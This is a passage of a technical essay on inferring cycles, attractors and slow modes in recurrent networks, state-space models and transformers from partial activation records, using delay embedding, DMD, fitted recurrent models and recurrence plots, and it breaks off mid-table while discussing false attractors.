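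Stark, Broomhead and Davies (2003) extend the theory to random inputs in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing*. Richter and Schreiber summarize the main result in *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms*. For almost every sequence of random influences, 2m + 1 values are enough, but we have to know the sequence, because each one gives a different map from states to delay vectors. To fit randomness into the equations above, the theorem treats the entire infinite sequence of draws as the state of the source and shifts it by one place per step. *State-Space Reconstruction*, an annotated bibliography, calls this treatment unfortunate.

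Richter and Schreiber illustrate this with a point that turns by a fixed angle at each step while its distance from the centre varies at random. We record only its horizontal position. If the distance were always 1, two successive readings would be enough to locate the point. With random distances, trajectories cross, and the readings no longer determine what comes next. If we know the distances, we can divide each reading by its distance and recover the circle.

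Sometimes the random influences are visible in the record itself. Richter and Schreiber also simulated a damped oscillator that received kicks of random strength at random times. The delay vectors showed a clear structure when the kicks came between one and three periods apart, which gave the oscillator time to relax, but not when they came at most half a period apart. A language model is closer to the second case, since it receives a token at every step.

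Tokens take little space to store, and we don't need to store the random draws, because a draw affects the next state only through the token it selects. Anyone with the weights can feed the stored tokens back through the model and recompute its activations, up to rounding. For a looped transformer that starts from random noise, they also need the random seed. Reconstruction is therefore most useful when the weights are unavailable or the full activations are too large to keep.

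If the tokens are lost, another option is to record several signals at once. Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues (1998), in *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise*, prove an embedding theorem for simultaneous signals from some random systems, including a fixed map with an independent random displacement added at each step. Sampled tokens are not such displacements, because their probabilities depend on the state, so the theorem suggests this approach could work for a language model but does not guarantee it.

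### A fixed state space

A recurrent network or a state-space model has the same number of state variables and the same update rule at every step. A transformer's cache grows with each token, so its number of state variables also grows.

A transformer has a fixed state space if the software keeps only the last w tokens and recomputes all activations from them at each step, numbering positions from the start of the window. Greedy decoding must then eventually loop, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows only V^w different windows, so one of them must recur within V^w steps.

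We can't lower this bound without knowing more about the model. For example, with two tokens and w = 3 there are eight windows, and a model that keeps writing 00010111 passes through all eight before any of them recurs. For V = 50,000 and w = 1,000, the bound is about 10^4699 steps. If the model chose tokens as if at random, the first recurrence would typically come after about the square root of that many steps, or about 10^2350. Real repetition loops start within thousands of tokens, so they must have another cause.

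The exponent is w only if the software recomputes the window after dropping the oldest tokens. Some software instead keeps the cache entries it has already computed for later tokens, and these still depend on the dropped ones. In a model with L layers, this dependence can reach back about L·w tokens, which raises the exponent to about L·w. A recurrent network also has finitely many states, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of bits. With 1,000 units at 16 bits each, it has about 10^4816 possible states, so this count is no more helpful than the one for the window.

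With a growing context, the argument fails altogether, because no state ever occurs twice. For example, suppose a model writes one more 0 than last time and then a 1:

0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 …

In principle, a model with an unlimited context could continue this forever without entering a loop. A model with a window of w tokens would end in a loop, because eventually a run of zeros would fill the window, and the model would output the same next token every time the window contained only zeros. If that token were 0, the model would write zeros forever, and if it were 1, no run of zeros could be longer than w.

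To study a transformer with a growing context, we can compare its activations at the same word in successive repetitions and check whether the differences shrink. This treats the growth of the context as a slow drift in the rule, which can be hard to see in a short record. Suppose attention is spread evenly over a 1,000-token prompt and all the copies of a 20-token sentence. The prompt receives 33% of the attention after 100 repetitions, 31% after 110, and 20% after 200. A model fitted to those first ten additional repetitions would miss most of this change. The change might strengthen the loop or eventually let the transformer leave it.

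### Smooth updates

Takens assumed that the update and its inverse are smooth. A recurrent network with tanh units has a smooth update. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not smooth at zero, but it never stretches distances. In place of smoothness, the 1991 extension requires only a limit on how much the update stretches distances.

The choice of a token is a more serious problem. Suppose two states have almost identical activations, and the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Greedy decoding may pick a different token in each state, and the next inputs then differ by a fixed amount, however close the two states were. No limit on stretching can hold at such a boundary, so the 1991 extension fails too.

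Storing the tokens also solves this problem. For each token, the network's update is a map that is as smooth as its units allow. The model is a collection of these maps, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the stored tokens specify which one to apply at each step. When the choice of map is random, this is an iterated function system, which Stark and colleagues' 2003 results include as a special case. Broomhead, Huke and colleagues combine such systems with delay embedding to model digital communication channels. A channel whose state depends on the symbols it has carried is probably the closest classical counterpart to a network driven by tokens.

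We should still use the activations as the state, not the tokens alone. Stark's theorems require a state with at least one dimension, and they can fail if the state is one of finitely many points. In the extreme case where the system has only one possible state, every reading is the same, so no history of readings contains information about the input.

The inverse may not exist either. ReLU units turn all negative values into zero, and a state-space model can multiply its memory by a coefficient close to zero. Two different pasts can then merge into one state, and no later reading will separate them. A later theorem by Takens, restated in *Inferring Coupling of Distributed Dynamical Systems via Transfer Entropy* (Cliff, Prokopenko and Fitch, 2016), covers updates without an inverse. It uses past values to identify the present state, which is what we need to tell whether a model is stuck now.

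### A low-dimensional attractor, visited many times

The theorem determines how many values each delay vector needs, but we also need enough delay vectors to cover the attractor. For every point to have a neighbour within a tenth of the attractor's width, we need roughly 10 points for a one-dimensional curve, 100,000 for five dimensions and 10 billion for ten.

A recurrent network that performs a simple task many times may well meet this condition. Language models of any kind probably don't when they write ordinary text, because they rarely return to the same situation. They do return in a repetition loop, but then the record covers only the loop.

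A system can also have several sets of states that trajectories never leave on their own. *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026) notes that outside forcing can make a system jump from one set to another. The two-unit tanh network with two stable fixed points also has a cycle, and ten thousand steps at one fixed point would not show the other fixed point or the cycle.

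We can address this by pooling many runs from different starting points. Looped transformers suit this approach especially well. For a given text, the passes through the shared block form an autonomous system of fixed size, which meets most of the theorem's assumptions, and we can start it from hundreds of random latent states. But each text has a different representation e and therefore defines a different system, so we shouldn't pool runs across texts unless we also record e.

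### A record that depends on the relevant activity

The recorded quantity has to respond to the activity we want to detect. A ReLU unit that stays at zero throughout a loop contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Symmetry can also make two states look the same in the record. The tanh network rests near (0.96, 0.96) or (−0.96, −0.96), and the overall size of its activity is the same in both, so recording only the size doesn't show which state the network is in.

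In a recurrent network with dense connections, most units affect most others within a few steps, so it's reasonable to record a typical unit. This is not the case for state-space models such as the linear recurrent unit that Ostrow and colleagues studied. Its update matrix is diagonal, so each number in a layer's memory evolves without influence from the others. The history of one number, however long, contains no information about the rest except what comes from their common input. It's better to record the layer's output, which mixes these numbers.

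Which layer the record comes from also matters, because when a transformer or a stacked state-space model reads a text, lower layers influence higher ones but not the reverse. In Stark's terms, the lower layers are the input source and the higher layers are the driven system. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise and its detection* (2025) states the two embedding theorems for such a pair. Readings from the source reconstruct only the source, while enough readings from the driven system typically reconstruct both. A record from layer 5 therefore can't show what layer 20 does with the same text, but a record from layer 20 might contain information about both. During generation, the chosen token carries some information from the top of the model back to the bottom, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 this is less than 16 bits per step.

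Even recordings from a high layer can miss a loop. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, so a signal can pass through the sum without changing a given layer's own units. If a few attention heads elsewhere sustain the loop, the recorded units may stay almost constant. Recording several units from several layers, including high ones, is safest. *Generalized Theorems for Nonlinear State Space Reconstruction* (Deyle and Sugihara, 2011) extends the embedding theorems to combinations of several recorded series.

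| Assumption | Recurrent network | State-space model | Transformer | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside input | Only in closed loop | Only in closed loop | Only in closed loop | Store every token |
| Deterministic update | Under greedy decoding | Under greedy decoding | Under greedy decoding | Store the sampled tokens |
| Fixed state space | Yes | Yes | No, the cache grows | Compare successive repetitions |
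| Smooth update | Not where the token changes | Not where the token changes | Not where the token changes | Use a separate map for each token |
| Attractor visited many times | Often, on simple tasks | Rarely, in ordinary text | Rarely, in ordinary text | Pool many runs |
| Informative record | Most units, if densely connected | Layer outputs, not single memory entries | Higher layers rather than lower ones | Combine several layers |

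### How many units are enough?

Delay embedding uses a long history to make up for having few units. If we can record many units at once, we may be able to see the shape of the activity directly. Neuroscientists do this with hundreds of neurons out of millions or more, and usually find that a few dimensions describe most of the activity. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) surveys 20 experiments that recorded between 20 and 993 units, in which 1 to 12 dimensions captured much of the variance. It then examines when we can trust the shape seen in such a small sample.

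Gao and colleagues first limit how many dimensions the activity can have. Suppose a trajectory lasts for a time T, and its activity pattern takes a correlation time c to change appreciably. The trajectory can't move in new directions faster than this, so it can explore at most about √(2/π)·T/c dimensions. For a monkey's arm movement of 600 milliseconds and an assumed correlation time of 60 milliseconds, that makes about eight. They call this number the neural task complexity. If the task has another parameter, such as the direction of the movement, the complexity also grows with the number of correlation lengths that fit into that parameter's range. Beyond this limit, recording more neurons during the same task adds no new dimensions.

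The theory then treats the recorded neurons as a random projection, a view of the activity along randomly chosen directions. To compare two activity patterns, we can add the squared differences over the M recorded units and scale the sum to the whole network. If the differences across units behave like independent draws from a bell curve, the typical relative error is √(2/M), or 14% for 100 units. This error doesn't depend on the total number of units, so 100 units can be as informative about a network of a million as about one of ten thousand.

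We can reconstruct the whole trajectory only if all the distances are roughly right at once. The chance of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially with M, so the M we need grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinct patterns. Gao and colleagues find that the required number of neurons is proportional to the number of task parameters times the logarithm of the complexity. Raising the complexity from 8 to 64 would only double the number of neurons required. They confirmed several predictions of the theory in recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in different directions.

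The result depends on trajectories being oriented randomly enough relative to the units. Suppose only 10 of a network's 10,000 units carry a cycle. A random sample of 100 units would miss all ten about 90% of the time. With a language model, we can avoid this risk by computing random mixtures of all the units while the model runs and storing only the mixtures. Electrodes in the brain also record mixtures, though not by design, because a single electrode often picks up several neurons. *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting* (Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues, 2019) shows that population activity can be estimated accurately without first separating the neurons' signals.

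Gao and colleagues' theory also concerns activity averaged over many repetitions of a task. Averaging could hide loops. If the four-state cycle starts at a different point in each run, the values 0.96 and −0.96 cancel, and the average shows no cycle.

Random projections approximately preserve distances, but Takens' theorem does not guarantee that a delay map will. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that a delay map can place nearby states far apart and distant ones close together, even when it is one-to-one. A large sample of units can therefore represent the geometry more faithfully than a long history of one unit.

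Even a perfect picture of the geometry doesn't determine the dynamics. Suppose one network copies its input, h(t+1) = x(t), and its inputs go round a circle. A second network receives no input and rotates its own state by the same angle at each step. Every unit in the first network has the same activity as its counterpart in the second. If we push both networks off the circle, the first returns at the next step and the second never does. The eigenvalues have size 0 in the first network and size 1 in the second, but the undisturbed activity alone can't reveal this difference, however many units we record. Accurate forecasts don't show that we've recovered the dynamics either. *Prediction in Projection* (Garland and Bradley, 2015) found that even incomplete embeddings can predict surprisingly well. To tell the two networks apart, we need to know their inputs or see how they respond to a push.

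## How are cycles and slow modes read off from a fitted model of the dynamics?

So far, we have calculated eigenvalues from a known update rule. A partial record doesn't include the rule, so we have to estimate it from the recorded values. Each method can fit only certain kinds of rule, which limits what it can find. A linear rule, for example, can describe a decaying cycle but not a limit cycle.

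### The one-step matrix

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which Schmid introduced for studying fluid flows, fits one matrix to the whole record. Prokop and Gelens (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, describe the procedure. We write the recorded states x(1) to x(m−1) side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the states one step later, x(2) to x(m), as the columns of X′. We then choose the matrix A that makes the sum of squared differences between AX and X′ as small as possible. The solution is

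A = X′X⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which takes the place of an inverse when X has none. If the rows of X are linearly independent, X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The eigenvectors of A are the modes. The modulus (size) of an eigenvalue gives the growth or decay of its mode per step, and its angle gives the rotation per step.

Suppose A has an eigenvalue with a modulus of 0.99 and an angle of 2π/7. The angle is a seventh of a full turn, so the activity returns to the same phase every seven steps. Its amplitude falls by 1% per step, or about 7% per cycle. After about 100 steps, or 14 cycles, the amplitude has dropped to 1/e (37%) of its initial value.

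The history of a single unit y contains the same information, because this mode obeys

y(t+1) = 1.2345y(t) − 0.9801y(t−1)

The last coefficient, without its minus sign, is the square of the modulus. If we estimate it as 1 instead of 0.98, a 2% error, the fitted cycle never dies away. The table shows how strongly the prediction depends on the modulus.

| Fitted modulus | Steps to fall by a factor of e | Amplitude after 100 steps | Amplitude after 700 steps |
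|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | about 50 | 13% | below 0.001% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 37% | 0.09% |
| 0.995 | about 200 | 61% | 3% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | never falls | 100% | 100% |
| 1.001 | grows | 111% | 201% |

An estimate of 1.00 ± 0.01 is thus compatible with a cycle that lasts forever and with one that fades in 100 steps.

Noise in the readings tends to lower the modulus, because it makes the recorded states larger without helping to predict the next ones. Suppose a cycle in two units has amplitude 1 and never decays, and every reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a long record, least squares multiplies the modulus by 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98, where 0.5 is the mean square of each unit's activity and 0.01 is the variance of the noise. The permanent cycle then appears to fade in about 50 steps. Normalization can instead raise the modulus. If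 a decaying cycle makes up the whole state and we scale every recorded state to length 1, the decay disappears from the data and DMD gives a modulus of exactly 1.

We can't tell from a modulus of 1, even a correct one, whether a cycle attracts. If we apply DMD to the tanh network after it has settled into its four-state cycle, we get the linear network a′ = b, b′ = −a, which reproduces the record perfectly. After a small push, the tanh network returns to its original cycle, while the linear network stays on a different one. We can't see this difference in the settled record because it contains no pushes.

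An eigenvalue of exactly 1 is also ambiguous, because it can come from a line attractor or from a constant input. The rule we derived from unit a's history in the line attractor has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. A single unit with the update a′ = 0.5a + 1, where the constant input is 1, obeys the same rule but has only one fixed point, at 2. More runs from different starting states would distinguish the two systems, because only the line attractor settles at different values.

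### Delay stacking and the Koopman operator

With a partial record, we can apply DMD to delay vectors instead of single readings. For three units and ten successive time steps, each column of X has 30 entries. If there are no more than 30 pairs of successive columns, some matrix will usually fit them exactly, even if the record is pure noise. The usual remedy is to use a singular value decomposition to find the r directions in which the columns vary most, and keep only those. Prokop and Gelens point out that a small r loses part of the dynamics and a large r amplifies noise.

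Delay stacking also lets a linear rule reproduce repeating patterns of any shape. Any record that repeats every seven steps satisfies y(t+7) = y(t), so seven delays are enough for a perfect fit. The eigenvalues of this rule are the seven complex numbers whose seventh power is 1, evenly spaced around the unit circle. If a unit is active once every seven steps and silent otherwise, all seven contribute to its activity. They are harmonics of a single cycle, so counting them as separate processes would be a mistake. Once a language model's activations repeat exactly, we know before fitting that the eigenvalues will have modulus 1.

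The Koopman operator explains why a linear fit can also work for a nonlinear system. It takes a function g of the state and returns the function whose value at a state h is g(F(h)), the value g will have one step later. This operation is linear even when F is not, because the next value of g₁ + g₂ is the next value of g₁ plus the next value of g₂. The drawback is that there are infinitely many functions to track.

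Sometimes adding a few functions of the variables is enough to make nonlinear rules linear. For example, the rules a′ = 0.9a and b′ = 0.5b + a² are nonlinear because of the a² term. If we add the function c = a², the rules become a′ = 0.9a, b′ = 0.5b + c and c′ = 0.81c, which are all linear. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenvalue 0.81 is the square of 0.9 and doesn't correspond to another independent process.

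Prokop and Gelens credit Rowley, Mezić and colleagues with showing that DMD approximates the Koopman operator using the recorded variables alone. Extended DMD adds nonlinear functions of these variables, such as squares and products, before the fit. A delay stack adds earlier readings instead, so we don't have to guess the right functions, but we still have to choose the delays and the rank. Prokop and Gelens warn that both DMD and extended DMD generalize poorly when switching, noise or short transients dominate the data.

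### DMD on language-model activations

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, applied DMD from one token to the next. They fine-tuned a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model, with three to seven billion parameters, to classify sentiment, hate speech or fake news. They recorded the feedforward block's output at every token in one layer from the upper half of each model, and subtracted the output for an empty prompt. They fitted plain and delay-stacked DMD, kept the five strongest modes, and ranked the tokens by how far each moved the activations along those modes. These rankings agreed better with GPT-4.1's rankings of important words than the rankings from three standard attribution methods did.

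This is evidence that the modes carry some information about the input, but not that the model has slow or cyclic dynamics of its own. The models were reading texts, so an eigenvalue could reflect the rhythm of the text. Most of the test texts had fewer than 70 tokens, while each activation vector has thousands of entries, so an unrestricted matrix could have fitted the activations from almost any text exactly.

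*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) instead fits one matrix per input topic across all the layers of a trained transformer, to compare topics. It contrasts this with Kim and colleagues (2026), who fit a matrix to each layer before training begins, to predict whether training will be unstable. It also cites two earlier papers that applied the method along the text rather than across layers. Akrout (2023) looked for drift and hallucination in sequences of embeddings, and Kayal and Tsatsaronis (2019) built sentence embeddings from delay-stacked DMD.

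In an ordinary transformer, a matrix fitted across layers averages over different maps, so an eigenvalue near 1 means that a direction changes little from layer to layer on average, not that the model would hold it indefinitely. Looped transformers are better suited to DMD because each pass repeats the same map. None of these studies uses DMD to detect repetition loops.

### Latent linear and switching linear models

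DMD treats the recorded values as the state. A latent linear model, also called a linear state-space model, assumes that the recorded units y are noisy readings of a small hidden state z:

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C·z(t) + v(t)

The matrix C describes how the hidden state z affects each recorded unit, u is any known input, w is noise that changes the state, and v is noise that affects only the readings. For a language model, u can represent the stored tokens. To fit the model, we choose a size for z and start with a guess for the matrices. We estimate the path of z from the whole record, update the matrices to fit this path, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change. We then compute the eigenvalues of A. Because the model treats noise in the readings separately, it can in principle avoid DMD's bias towards fast decay.

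A linear model still can't describe a network with two separate attractors. Suppose we pool runs of the tanh network that rest at (0.96, 0.96) with runs that rest at (−0.96, −0.96). The best linear rule leaves both states unchanged, so it must also leave every state on the line between them unchanged, which gives the fitted model a line attractor instead of two separate attractors.

A switching linear model avoids this by using several linear rules, each with its own matrix A and constant vector b, and a label that shows which rule applies at each step. Fitting estimates the rules, the labels, and the probabilities of switching between rules. In this example, one rule could describe the activity near each resting state. The eigenvalues of each A show whether activity decays under that rule, and the rule's fixed point is (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix.

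This formula magnifies errors in b along slow modes. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99, it multiplies b by 100, so an error of 0.01 in b moves the fixed point by 1. The calculated point may also lie in a region where another rule applies, so the model never comes to rest there. We also have to choose the number of rules. An unrecorded input can look like a change of rule.

For a recurrent language model, we wouldn't have to infer the labels, because the tokens specify which map applies. A loop of seven tokens uses at most seven maps, and we could use the eigenvalues of their product to check whether a small perturbation shrinks from one repetition to the next. However, to estimate the maps, we need records in which the state varies when the same token recurs, and an exact loop doesn't provide this variation.

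### Recurrent networks fitted to recordings

A recurrent network can have several attractors, limit cycles or chaos, so it can represent behaviour that no single linear model can. We fit such a network to the record and then analyse it in place of the original system. Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023), in *CORNN*, do this quickly for thousands of units. Their model has one unit for each recorded unit and follows

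r(t+1) = (1 − α)·r(t) + α·tanh(W·r(t) + V·u(t))

where α is the time step divided by the units' decay time, W contains the connection weights and V the input weights. During fitting, they predict each step from the recorded activity at the step before, so errors don't build up over time. If we subtract (1 − α)·r(t) from both sides and divide by α, each unit's weights appear only inside a single tanh. This makes the problem similar to logistic regression, and Dinc and colleagues choose an error measure that has no misleading local minima. They also set each unit's connection to itself to zero. Activity changes little in one short time step, so self-connections could predict most of it without capturing how the units interact.

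Dinc and colleagues tested how well a fitted model recovers dynamics on a simulated network of 5,000 units that had learned to respond after a set time. An input started activity resembling a limit cycle. They observed only 500 of the units, and the fitted model used different equations from the network's and decay times that were off by about 10%. They then gave the network a small distracting input that was absent from the training data. The fitted model still reproduced the activity of the 500 units and the network's output, even though its weights matched the true ones poorly.

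The model's return to its cycle after the distractor is better evidence for an attractor than an accurate forecast of undisturbed activity, because a model with a neutral cycle would not have returned. But the 100 training trials included random noise that pushed the network off its cycle, so the model had examples of the network returning. A language model that loops under greedy decoding provides almost no such examples. Dinc and colleagues caution that perturbation experiments must confirm any claim about attractors.

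Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, fit networks in which a few numbers determine the activity of all the units. The weight matrix is a product MNᵀ, where M and N have only R columns each. The activity is then x = Mz, and the R numbers in z follow

z(t+1) = a·z(t) + (1 − a)·Nᵀφ(M·z(t)) + noise

where φ is the units' nonlinear function. If R is 2, two typical noise-free units are enough to determine z once we know their rows of M.

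Pals and colleagues fit the network by keeping a set of candidate paths for z. At each step they extend every path using both the model and the recording, give more weight to paths that fit the recording well, and replace unlikely paths with copies of likely ones. They tested this on data from an oscillating rank-2 network with strong noise in its dynamics and more noise in the readings. The fitted network recovered both the oscillation and the amount of noise in the dynamics. In another test, the original network stored an angle using an approximate ring attractor, a closed curve of states that barely change, and the fitted network reproduced the ring accurately.

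Estimating the noise matters because random kicks can sustain a cycle that would otherwise die away. If a cycle has a modulus of 0.99, kicks with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step keep the activity at a standard deviation of about 0.7. A deterministic model could fit a long record of this activity only with a cycle that sustains itself.

Low rank also makes it easier to find every fixed point of the fitted network. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off, so 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations, each with its own linear rule. Pals and colleagues prove that in a network of rank R, the number of combinations the network can reach grows only like the number of units to the power R. For 100 units and rank 2, at most 5,051 combinations need checking.

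Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, fitted recurrent networks to chaotic systems, including the Lorenz system with only y and z recorded. They proved that training gradients stay bounded for networks that settle into a stable fixed point or cycle but explode for chaotic ones. Some training methods avoid exploding gradients by forcing the network to settle, so the fitted network has a fixed point or cycle whatever the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead let the network run freely and periodically reset its state to match the data. The best interval between resets was close to the time a small error takes to double, which was 46 steps for their fully observed Lorenz system.

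Scoring the networks that had seen only y and z involved fitting a new readout from the first ten network states to the first ten readings of all three variables, then comparing the attractors in the full space. The scores are reported as curves over different reset intervals, with no single success rate. This is a fairly easy case of partial observation, because y has opposite signs on mirror-image trajectories and so distinguishes them, which z alone cannot do. The new readout also needs a few readings of x, and we would have no such readings for units we can never record.

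### Recurrence plots

A recurrence plot shows when a system returns to an earlier state, without fitting any model. We compare the recorded states, or delay vectors, at every pair of times i and j, and put a dot at (i, j) if they are closer than some threshold. The main diagonal is always full because every state matches itself. A lasting seven-step cycle adds unbroken parallel diagonals every seven steps across the whole plot. A state at rest produces a solid block, white noise produces scattered dots, and chaos typically produces short, broken diagonals.

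The decaying cycle from earlier gives a different picture. Suppose it starts with an amplitude of 1 and the threshold is 0.1. At the start, states seven steps apart differ by 0.07 and count as recurrences, but states 14 steps apart differ by 0.13 and don't. After 100 steps the amplitude has shrunk enough that the next four returns all count. After about 300 steps all later states lie within 0.1 of each other, so the stripes merge into a block. A record that ended before then would already show the decay, because its stripes would fade with distance from the main diagonal.

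Whether a recurrence plot shows the decay depends on how we measure distance. *Chaos in reason* compares the hidden states of language models mainly by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two states but not on their lengths. In the decaying cycle, the angle between states seven steps apart is always zero, so a recurrence plot based on cosine distance would show the same full stripes as for a cycle that never decays.

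*Chaos in reason* also reports that recurrence plots of language models look like those of the Lorenz system. This resemblance is weak evidence for chaos, since text that returns to earlier topics could also produce short, broken diagonals. Recurrence plots are more useful for finding candidate cycles and their periods, which we can then test by other means.

### What good predictions leave open

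Choosing the fitted model with the lowest prediction error may not show whether a cycle decays or persists. Suppose a cycle has amplitude 1 and a true modulus of 0.99, and noise typically moves the next state by 0.05. A model with a modulus of 1 adds an error of 0.01 at each step. This raises the typical prediction error only from 0.050 to 0.051, because the squares of independent errors add.

Predicting further ahead makes this difference easier to detect, but if the system is chaotic, the slightest error in the starting state eventually makes even a perfect model's trajectory unrelated to the real one. The perfect model's mean squared error is then twice the variance of the activity, while a model that comes to rest at the average has an error of only one variance and so scores better. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore compare how often the model and the system visit each region of state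 space, and how much of their activity occurs at each frequency. These measures avoid the problem with chaos, but they still can't distinguish the tanh network's limit cycle from the linear network's copy of it.

Another common test is to have the model predict the activity of units withheld from its input. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *When predict can also explain*, examine a version called co-smoothing. The model is trained on two groups of units. In new trials, it receives only the first group's activity, estimates the hidden state from it, and predicts the second group's activity. Dabholkar and Barak fitted 30 models to simulated data from a 128-unit network that stored two bits and so had four stable states. For models that did well on this test, they could decode the network's true state from the model's state. But they often couldn't decode the model's state from the network's,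 because some of these models had dynamics that the network didn't have.

In a simpler example, the data came from a system that cycled through four states in a nearly fixed order and produced noisy readings. One model fitted with eight states included this cycle but also had a path into it and another out of it. The extra states produced the same readings as the true ones, so the predictions were no worse and didn't reveal the error. Someone examining this model would see activity entering the cycle from outside and might conclude that the cycle attracts nearby activity, although the path into it exists only in the model.

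Dabholkar and Barak therefore add a second test, few-shot co-smoothing. They freeze the fitted model, set aside another group of units, and use only a few trials to learn to predict these units' activity from the model's hidden state. Unnecessary states make this harder because they divide the data. With 40 readings and four equally common states, each state has ten readings for estimating a unit's average activity. If the model splits every state into two equally common ones, each new state has only five readings, and the variance of the estimates doubles. The disadvantage disappears with enough data, so the number of trials should be as small as reliable scoring allows.

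Among the simulated models with almost identical ordinary scores, those that did better with two trials had fewer extra dynamics. Dabholkar and Barak also tested the method on four sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, where the true state is unknown. They assumed that extra dynamics would differ between models, so they measured how well each model's hidden state could be decoded from those of the other good models. The few-shot scores correlated with this measure too. For a language model, we could similarly set aside some units and predict them from a few runs. A good few-shot score would make it less likely that the fitted model has extra states, but the linear copy of the tanh network's cycle would also pass, because it has none.

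## When does recording only some units produce an attractor that is not there?

A model fitted to only some of a network's units can contain a false attractor when signals from unrecorded units sustain the recorded activity. The model lacks those units, so feedback among its own units sustains the activity instead. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows when this happens, using simulated networks whose true dynamics were known.

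They record the activity of only d of the D units in a "teacher" network, fit a "student" model to this record, and compare the student's eigenvalues and attractors with the teacher's. The task was fairly easy because the teacher's input was either known exactly or pure noise, and in most tests the student's units obeyed the same equation as the teacher's.

### Two circuits that remember in different ways

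The first two teachers have the task of adding up an input u over time. Both follow

τ dz/dt = −z + J·z + b·u

where z contains the activities of the D units, J contains their connection weights, b determines how the input reaches them, and τ is the time an isolated unit takes to fall to 37% of its activity. The eigenvalues of J have a different meaning from those of the one-step matrices in earlier sections. A mode with eigenvalue λ decays over a time τ/(1 − λ), so a mode with λ = 0 fades as fast as an isolated unit, and one with λ = 1 never fades. For a complex λ, we use its real part.

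The first teacher is an approximate line attractor with 500 units. One eigenvalue is 0.999 and the others are 0.2, so activity lasts about 1,000τ in one direction and 1.25τ in the others.

The second teacher is a feedforward chain, also with 500 units. Each link passes its activity to the next and receives nothing back. A memory moves along the chain for roughly 500τ and disappears at the end, even though every eigenvalue is 0, which makes this an extreme case of non-normal dynamics. Each link is a pattern of activity across all the units, so the chain isn't visible in any single unit. Every link also has a direct connection to the final link, which keeps most of the activity in a few dimensions.

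Qian and colleagues recorded 25 units (5%) of each circuit for 50τ. They fitted a latent linear model with five hidden variables to each record and gave it the true input. The models reproduced both records very well. To look for a line attractor, they used a score that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2023, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest and second-longest decay times. Nair and colleagues counted a score above 1 as an approximate line attractor, meaning that one mode lasts more than twice as long as any other. Both fitted models scored above 6, a ratio of more than 64, but only the first circuit actually has a line attractor, and its fitted decay time was too short.

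Five hidden variables can't form a chain of 500 links, and a chain of five would retain an input for only about 5τ. A model this small can retain it for longer only if it has an eigenvalue close to 1.

The record was also short compared with either circuit's memory. If we ignore the chain's extra connections and give all its links the same pulse, about 90% of its total activity remains after 50τ, compared with 95% in the line attractor. After 500τ, 2% would remain, compared with 61%. A longer record would therefore help to tell these two circuits apart, but even an infinitely long one doesn't remove the underlying error.

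### How the fit creates feedback

To show this, Qian and colleagues replaced the input with independent noise ξ of equal strength in every unit. The teacher now follows τ dz/dt = −z + B·z + ξ, and the student has the same form, with d units x and weights A. They chose A to minimize the average squared size of

τ dx/dt + x − A·x

plus a penalty of ρ times the sum of the squared weights. For an infinitely long record, the answer is

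A = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

The symbols have the following meanings:

- B is the teacher's D × D matrix of true weights.
- S is the D × D covariance matrix of the teacher's activity. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the activities of units i and j.
- P is a d × D matrix that selects the recorded units, so x = Pz. Each row has a single 1 and is otherwise 0.
- Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged, so P S Pᵀ is the covariance of the recorded units alone.
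- I is the d × d identity matrix, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula is ordinary least squares, with ρI added to the average of xxᵀ before we invert it. We multiply the average of (τ dx/dt + x)xᵀ by this inverse. In the teacher's equation, τ dx/dt + x equals P(Bz + ξ). The noise at each moment is independent of the current activity, so its contribution to the first average goes to zero over a long record, leaving P B S Pᵀ.

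If we record every unit and let ρ go to zero, the formula gives A = BSS⁻¹ = B, which is correct. With some units missing, we can split the matrices into recorded (r) and unrecorded (u) parts and rewrite the formula without the penalty as

A = B_rr + B_ru S_ur S_rr⁻¹

The first term contains the true weights among the recorded units. In the second, B_ru contains the weights from unrecorded to recorded units, and S_ur S_rr⁻¹ gives the best linear prediction of the unrecorded activity from the recorded activity. The fit therefore attributes any hidden input that the recorded activity can predict to the weights among the recorded units. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and more data doesn't reduce it.

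The smallest example is a chain of two units. Unit 2 excites unit 1 with a weight of 1, and unit 1 has no connection back to unit 2. If unit 2's activity has a variance of 1, the covariance between the units is 0.5 and the variance of unit 1 is 1.5. When we record only unit 1, the fit gives it a self-connection of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, although its true self-connection is 0.

The false connection grows with the length of the chain. The table shows the same calculation when we record only the last unit.

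| Units in the chain | Fitted connection to itself | Fitted decay time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1τ |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5τ |
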